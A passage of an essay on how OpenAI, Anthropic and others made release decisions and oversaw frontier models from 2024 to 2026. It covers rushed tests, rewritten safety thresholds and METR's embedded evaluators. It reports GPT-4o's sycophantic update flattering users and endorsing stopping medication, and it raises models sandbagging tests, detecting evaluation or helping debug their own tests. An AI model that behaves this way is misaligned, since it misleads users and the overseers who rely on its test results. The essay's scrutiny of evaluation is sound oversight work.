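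Taking precautions also doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The company could still add protections, but it had also hoped that thresholds would act as clear red lines and persuade other companies and governments to respond together. An inconclusive result is much less persuasive than a positive finding.

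### Rewriting the rule

A company can change a rule it wrote itself, and the temptation is greatest when a model is close to the threshold. The people changing the rule then know which model the old version would stop and what the company would lose by stopping.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

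The argument for this clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. If terrorists can get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest users without preventing an attack. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is harder to find or use, or when the rival might later strengthen its safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, though it would let through nine times as many attempts as before. Its condition on overall risk should prevent that unless nearly all the attackers would have succeeded elsewhere. But OpenAI makes this judgement itself, while it is losing customers to the rival. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

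Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause automatically if protections were not ready from version 3.0 of its policy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Kaplan argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

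Kaplan could be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Since then, its models had come close to the thresholds, the tests had proved ambiguous, and the American government had become less interested in regulation. The first two changes were foreseeable. Anthropic was always going to lose the most by pausing when a capable model was nearly ready, which is also when people outside the company would most want it to keep the promise.

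Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, defended the new version. He thought specific commitments had been a mistake and ambitious goals would work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rule. But he thought the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another.

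A public rule has some value even if the company can change it. Unlike the NASA manager who quietly waived the constraint on the shuttle's boosters, Anthropic had to publish and explain its change and face bad press. These burdens were too small to prevent this revision, but they may discourage a company from rewriting its policy for every launch.

TuttoTech reported that some observers had a different worry: that without fixed thresholds, risk could rise a little with each model and never set off an alarm. NASA came to accept O-ring damage in much the same way.

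### When the tests run out

A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it. Once models get nearly every question right, the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it. The company then has to write a harder test, which takes time, or rely on judgement.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. In the model's system card, Anthropic explained that most of its automated tests for this ability were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey asking its own staff whether the model could replace such a researcher. It also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to help debug the software that tested it. A model that helps debug its own tests could make itself look less capable,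 and rushed staff would be less likely to notice.

Staff surveys have problems as evidence. Employees may own shares in the company and know which answer would delay the launch. They may also be mistaken, as the developers in METR's first trial were about their own speed. A small survey can also miss a minority view. If one employee in ten would say the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

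Asking staff is reasonable because they know what an entry-level researcher does all day, including the parts no test covers, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. A saturated test would not have given Anthropic a useful score. The company could get better answers by surveying people outside the launch team, keeping their replies anonymous and deciding beforehand how many worried replies would trigger a closer look.

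OpenAI defines one of its thresholds partly by results. AI self-improvement becomes Critical if a model causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. Staff opinions matter less here because people can check the dates. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time anyone could confirm several months of such progress, the model would have been above the threshold for that long. The framework therefore includes a second, earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, but deciding whether an agent meets that description again requires judgement.

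Speedups of this kind can be measured. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That is well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, though the two companies' figures may not be directly comparable.

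### Harms that nobody listed

A threshold can stop a release only for a danger that someone has written down. OpenAI's first framework included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The 2025 version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

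"Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a faulty model cost each of 100 million users $100, the total would be $10 billion, far below that threshold. Requiring a danger to be measurable is also awkward, because the harms a company understands least are the hardest for it to write tests for.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the same revision removed persuasion from the tracked dangers, so mass manipulation no longer had a threshold that could hold back a model. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through rules on political use, investigations of misuse and work with lawmakers. These measures mostly take effect after release. Excessive flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o later that month,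 did not fit any of the three tracked categories either.

There is a reasonable case for a short list, because if every possible harm could trigger a halt, reviewers would have less time for the worst ones and staff might come to treat the process as paperwork. OpenAI also keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet track, including acting alone for long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests and helping with nuclear weapons. It can move an item to the main list when it understands the danger better. The second list helps with dangers that researchers already suspect, but someone still needs the authority to delay a release when a surprising test result fits neither list.

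### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI was still using its High and Critical thresholds when it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and it listed a halt to further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced the designation and set out the safeguards for it in the same document, *Path to Astra*.

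OpenAI therefore settled the most important protections when it already had a model that needed them, which advance rules are supposed to prevent. Anthropic had also deliberately left its higher safety levels vague. Both companies had a fair excuse, because it is hard to design protections against abilities that no model has yet shown. The new protections also required substantial resources. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

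In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and outside release, with a review before each stage. Since May, OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Laws like these make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own policy, but companies still write most of the thresholds themselves.

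Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 2026, adds a new set of Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and requires reviewers to decide explicitly whether a model's risk is acceptable. The independent critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but called the section on governance thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

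Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy now relies mainly on two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe the dangers of Anthropic's models even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for better protections. Mowshowitz said that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto big advances in capability, but he described the policy as a plan and not a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time.

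Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 rests on a series of claims, including that severe hidden misbehaviour across many situations is "very unlikely". Like the Nimrod's safety case, such a document can start from the answer its writers expect. The report does list ways Anthropic might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. It also contains a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is hardly independent. Anthropic was still revising its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and the report explains the updates.

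The Roadmap's goals are easier to check. In February, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for getting around its weapons filters that was at least as effective as the methods of the outsiders it pays to try. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. Meeting such a goal improves the safeguards, but it does not show whether a particular model is fit for release.

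At Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, the Los Angeles Times reported. This sounds rather like the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, but he did not name a test result that would make the company stop. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, claimed that Anthropic had just activated part of its safety framework, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

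On 30 November Amodei announced a more definite rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Two weeks is short, and the rule limits only one internal use of a model, not its release. But it applies whether or not anyone agrees that the model is dangerous, so an enthusiastic team can't avoid it by arguing that the risk is low.

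## Shortened tests and overruled testers, 2024–2025

OpenAI first applied its Preparedness Framework to a major launch in May 2024, when it released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 the year before, but staff had to finish the main tests of GPT-4o in about a week. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts, then withdrew the update within days. Employees and OpenAI have since described both decisions in enough detail to examine whether biased judgement, incentives or missing information best explains them.

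### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set the launch for 13 May 2024. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that OpenAI chose this date largely to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference the next day. Even a two-day delay would have defeated that purpose.

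The safety teams asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change. An anonymous source told the reporters that staff had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The Washington Post, whose account the Sun Journal reprinted, reported that the tests took one week. The two figures may cover different parts of the work.

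Before testing began, OpenAI also invited employees to a party celebrating the launch. One of the Post's three anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The "we" suggests that this person was an employee.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. But he admitted that the schedule had been squeezed and that this was not the best way to run them. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

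The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April, he and senior executives, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

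The fallback was a good idea. A company that dreads missing its date will accept more risk, which is why the limit D/(D + B) rose from 5% to 17% in the earlier example. If the company can show an older version on the same day, the loss from holding back the new one, D, might be only 0.5. With B still at 19, the limit falls to 0.5/19.5, or under 3%. The fallback also makes the party less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch something on 13 May whatever the tests found. But the fallback could help only if a week was long enough to find a problem.

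### Medium or high

Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety tests when it launched GPT-4o, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated the model's persuasion risk "medium" and had promised not to release any model rated "high".

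OpenAI denied releasing a high-risk model and blamed the higher ratings on a flaw in the later tests. It may well be right, but people tend to look harder for faults in evidence they dislike, as Ziva Kunda's caffeine experiment showed. It would therefore help to know whether anyone checked the original "medium" rating as carefully. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief is unlikely to report it.

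The week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, describes testing between early March and late June by more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. Some of this testing took place after the launch, but much of it concerned speech, and OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

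The work on speech was worth doing. OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated a user's voice without being asked, and built a filter to stop it. An early version correctly refused to identify people by their voices 83% of the time, and the deployed version did so 98% of the time. Holding features back let the company release text and images on schedule without rushing the rest, which is a sensible compromise if the released features have had enough testing.

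Incentives explain the May decision best. Executives heard the request for more time and refused it because of a competitor's event. Another week of tests might have given them information they lacked, but they chose to do without it. Biased judgement is harder to show because, although many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, that expectation may have been reasonable.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI that October, thought such incentives affect AI companies in general. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes his argument that a company's interests differ from society's. Brundage added that companies struggle to make credible promises about safety or to verify one another's, which further encourages them to cut corners. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to a rival without being able to prove that its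 model is safer.

Kahn and colleagues describe a similar dispute over o1, which OpenAI launched in September 2024. Many staff thought it was not ready, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly wanted it out quickly to impress investors during a funding round. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously, and the company first released only a less capable preview and a smaller version. The evidence of a rushed decision is weaker for o1 than for GPT-4o, where an OpenAI representative conceded that time had been short.

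### Months become days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its most powerful models from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called this reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The same tester, who was working on the forthcoming o3 model, said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less (quoted in Windows Central).

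OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is plausible when testers know what to look for, since a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet. TechBriefly relays a claim that some problems with GPT-4 were discovered only after two months of testing.

Suppose a tester has a 2% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. The chance of finding it within 60 days is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, but within seven days it is only 13%. Nine testers working independently for a week would do slightly better than one working for 60 days, so a company can sometimes make up for a shorter test by hiring more testers. But a laboratory experiment may take weeks however many people run it, and some faults appear only when a tester builds on what earlier attempts revealed.

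A former OpenAI employee quoted by Outsource Accelerator also objected that the company tested earlier "checkpoints", versions saved during development, and then released a different model. OpenAI maintained that the versions it tested were nearly final. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, worried that the company was skipping another kind of test on its most advanced models. In these tests, staff give a model extra training for a dangerous purpose, such as making a virus spread more easily, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. OpenAI had committed to running such tests.

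Several of the people testing OpenAI's models thought the tests had got worse, and they were in a better position to judge than outsiders. The reduction in time doesn't prove this by itself, because a short test can still be a good one. Extra time also wouldn't solve the problem they raised about checkpoints. If developers keep changing a model after the tests, even a small change may alter its behaviour in ways that nobody has checked.

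### An update that users liked

Two weeks later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem probably arose. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then have it write many answers, score them with several reward signals and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with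 them.

Adding a signal can change which answer wins. Suppose OpenAI's main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. With these same scores, the flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than a third.

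The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and drew on recent information. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Testers who felt something was off

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which tested the update on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. Users preferred the answers from the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

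OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it behaved, which it called a "vibe check". Some of them said this update felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never put the problem in its formal test report. In that case, the staff who made the final decision may have known less about the problem than their colleagues, as happened at NASA before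 the Challenger launch.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B tests deserved particularly little weight because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it, so the tests were likely to miss any harm that people enjoyed. Picking the most popular of several candidates made this worse, because the most flattering one had a good chance of winning.

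A favourable A/B test could even have been a reason for more concern. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 updates are too flattering, and 90% of these win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of the other 80. That gives 18 flattering winners and 48 others, so a winning update has a 27% chance of being too flattering, up from 20%. If testers feel uneasy about 70% of the flattering updates and 20% of the others, about 57% of the winners that worry them are too flattering. An expert's vague unease can therefore matter more than a precise A/B test result that doesn't measure the problem.

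Waiting would also have done little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it was able to withdraw the update quickly, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many of them.

All three explanations apply here to some degree. OpenAI lacked information because it had no specific test for sycophancy, but it could have had one. Sycophancy was against its written guidelines for the model, and Anthropic had developed a test for the problem in 2022. Altman and other executives had also received strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

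Enthusiasm probably biased the decision too, although much of it came from users. OpenAI measured their enthusiasm and trusted the result, which may have made the enthusiasm look like neutral evidence. A manager can more easily discount a colleague's excitement about a launch than a chart of what thousands of customers prefer.

This bias is hard to separate from incentives, because the number of people who came back to ChatGPT was both a measure of quality and a business goal. An executive who believed that returning users proved the update was good would have made the same choice as one who cared only about growth.

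### After the rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

But the previous version, called GG internally, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which flattered people less, did not become the default until August. A company that counts on being able to reverse a release therefore needs an acceptable earlier version to go back to.

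Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these cases didn't involve the withdrawn update, and we can't tell how many would have happened anyway. But they suggest that excessive agreement can do much more serious harm than irritating users, especially those prone to delusions.

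After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's own behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could also block a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could do so had mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. The company promised to stop a launch on the basis of testers' impressions even when the A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.

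The most useful part of OpenAI's new rule is that it shifts the burden of proof. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about cold O-rings, and his managers went ahead. Under the new rule, a tester with a similar worry doesn't have to quantify it. But whoever decides whether the worry is serious enough may want to launch. Former regulators at Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April update, and pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

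In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Seven weeks to build Codex

Calvin French-Owen enjoyed the rushed launch of Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits software, though most accounts of such launches come from people who were unhappy about them. He was an engineer on Codex, which OpenAI launched in spring 2025. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), he recalls that the team took only seven weeks to go from the first lines of code to the finished product.

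In November 2024, OpenAI decided to launch a coding agent the following year, and by February staff felt pressure to do it soon. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then woke at 5:30 with his newborn and was in the office by 7. He also worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five members of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. to get the software running, and were back at 8 for the announcement.

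He calls the launch one of the highlights of his career. He admired everyone on the team of about 17. They needed little direction, and when they asked for experienced engineers to help meet the launch date, two arrived the next day. In the 53 days after launch, Codex produced 630,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to software). That number shows that many people used it, but it doesn't measure how good the changes were.

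People understandably value such a sprint, but they may be poor judges of whether to stop it. The experiments on sunk costs suggest that someone who has given up parental leave and sleep for a launch will find it harder to walk away. Exhausted people may also miss faults. French-Owen doesn't describe how OpenAI decided that Codex was safe to release, so his account can't show that either problem affected the decision. He was also remembering a success, and engineers who worked just as hard on a failed product might describe the same hours very differently.

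French-Owen gives some reasons to think better of OpenAI's speed. He liked that the company changed direction when it learned something new instead of sticking to its plan, which is the opposite of escalation of commitment. He also saw many people working on safety, mainly on practical dangers such as self-harm and biological weapons, and thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. People with good intentions can still make a bad release decision, but their intentions are a reason to look at how a company sets its dates before blaming the people who have to meet them.

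### A model that OpenAI could not take back

That summer OpenAI also postponed publishing the weights of a new model, which it had planned for June 2025. Altman first put it off because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). Enthusiasm can evidently delay a release as well as hurry it, if a team thinks it can improve the model.

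On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but made the same point (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

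This reason fits the rule for release decisions, since a company can accept more risk with a system it can withdraw. OpenAI could therefore be right to launch a hosted model and delay an open-weight one even if it is equally confident in both.

Clark evidently supported the delay despite his enthusiasm. OpenAI may also have had less incentive to launch than it did with GPT-4o, since people can download an open-weight model without paying the company for each use. The company treated its missing information as a reason to wait, which it had not done with the sycophantic update in April.

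Altman did not say which risks worried him, and a company can cite safety when it wants more time for other reasons. But he gave no new launch date and said he did not know how long the tests would take, so the testers could follow up a worrying result without having to meet an announced deadline.

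## Outside reviewers and staged access, 2024–2026

The testers OpenAI overruled in April 2025 worked for OpenAI. Outside reviewers usually have less to gain from a launch and may find it easier to object to one, but they can judge only what the company shows them, and the company still makes the decision. A company can also give a model to a few customers first and learn from them, but this helps only if it is willing to stop the release when they find a problem.

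### What reviewers receive

METR, which ran the trials on developers' speed, has also assessed AI models since 2023. It takes no payment for this work, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to measure usage. METR was able to test the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' help because anyone can download the weights, but a review of published weights comes too late to stop the release.

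Reviews of other models have often come late too. METR dates its assessment of GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model. METR published its findings on o3 the day OpenAI launched it in April 2025, but cautioned that it had tested the model for a relatively short time and with only simple tools. A short test that finds no dangerous ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

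METR had also warned people not to assume that it officially oversaw the big AI companies and would speak up if anything was seriously wrong. Confidentiality agreements covered its early work with them, and it had lacked the access to evaluate their models properly.

Access has since improved. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might deliberately sabotage the company's work. METR reported receiving private evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a larger exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal model and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning from their customers. It can show reviewers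 when a model behaves well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it, which its answers alone may not reveal.

### A review three months late

In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review of this argument appeared on 8 May.

METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. It objected that Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument dealt with models that fully automate research, and overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up research before then.

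METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. This evidence suggests that the model was safe enough, but Anthropic did not have it in February, so the decision to release could have been a poor one even though it turned out well.

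METR's objections led Anthropic to prepare a revised report, and METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys. That could improve later decisions, but to affect the release, reviewers needed to see the survey while there was still time to repeat it.

### Moving evaluators into the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this timing problem. They work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they can start while a model is still in training. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation and urged other companies to adopt it. He wanted evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to study both the training process and the finished models.

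OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have editorial independence. But in October it had not yet presented its own plan for embedding them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators still had to settle what the evaluators could publish. The Reuters report *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

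One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would make staff less likely to speak as frankly as NASA's workers did after the Columbia accident. METR asked developers to allow private interviews, which seems better.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* added that Anthropic might share design details when a question required them, and that the six could not share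 what they learned with METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic set up three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

| Tier | What evaluators receive | What they may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
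| Second | More information | Their own findings, with redactions they can publicly dispute | None named |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

METR can therefore publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. This is partly reasonable, because a company that needed an evaluator's signature could blame the evaluator when something went wrong. But it also means that an evaluator with a serious objection has to persuade or embarrass executives.

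### How far the comparison with banks goes

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets early.

The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR is their authority. A bank does not choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, and their regulator can order it to change what it does. METR was invited by Anthropic, and Gyges argues that the company can take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check.

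Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, made a similar point about size in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Big banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience. Six people with an employee's access would also receive the same large volume of documents as an employee, and Krell thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with it.

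A small team can make up for some of this by sampling. If 20 of Anthropic's incident reports describe the same fault and METR reads a random tenth of all the reports, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one of the 20. If only one report mentions the fault, the chance is 10%. Six people could therefore have a good chance of finding a common problem that staff have stopped noticing, but they would probably miss a single warning, like the complaint from India about Bing's chatbot, unless somebody told them where to look. METR also has to choose the sample itself, because a company could otherwise pick the reports it likes.

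### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its responsible scaling officer, said the study began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from a company's private data.

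METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, the amount of code staff had written, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic excluded some sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, refused to provide relevant information.

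METR mainly used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but it was very unsure.

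The system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speedup at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included private data on models that Anthropic had not released. A reviewer who could test only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

Inside access also let METR see informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR sensibly treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because individuals' speed can differ from the speed of the whole company. Developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own speed.

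NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story, lists reasons to doubt the result. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have looked slower than it was. METR found no serious obstacle to further progress over the next year, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

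### Close to a threshold

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

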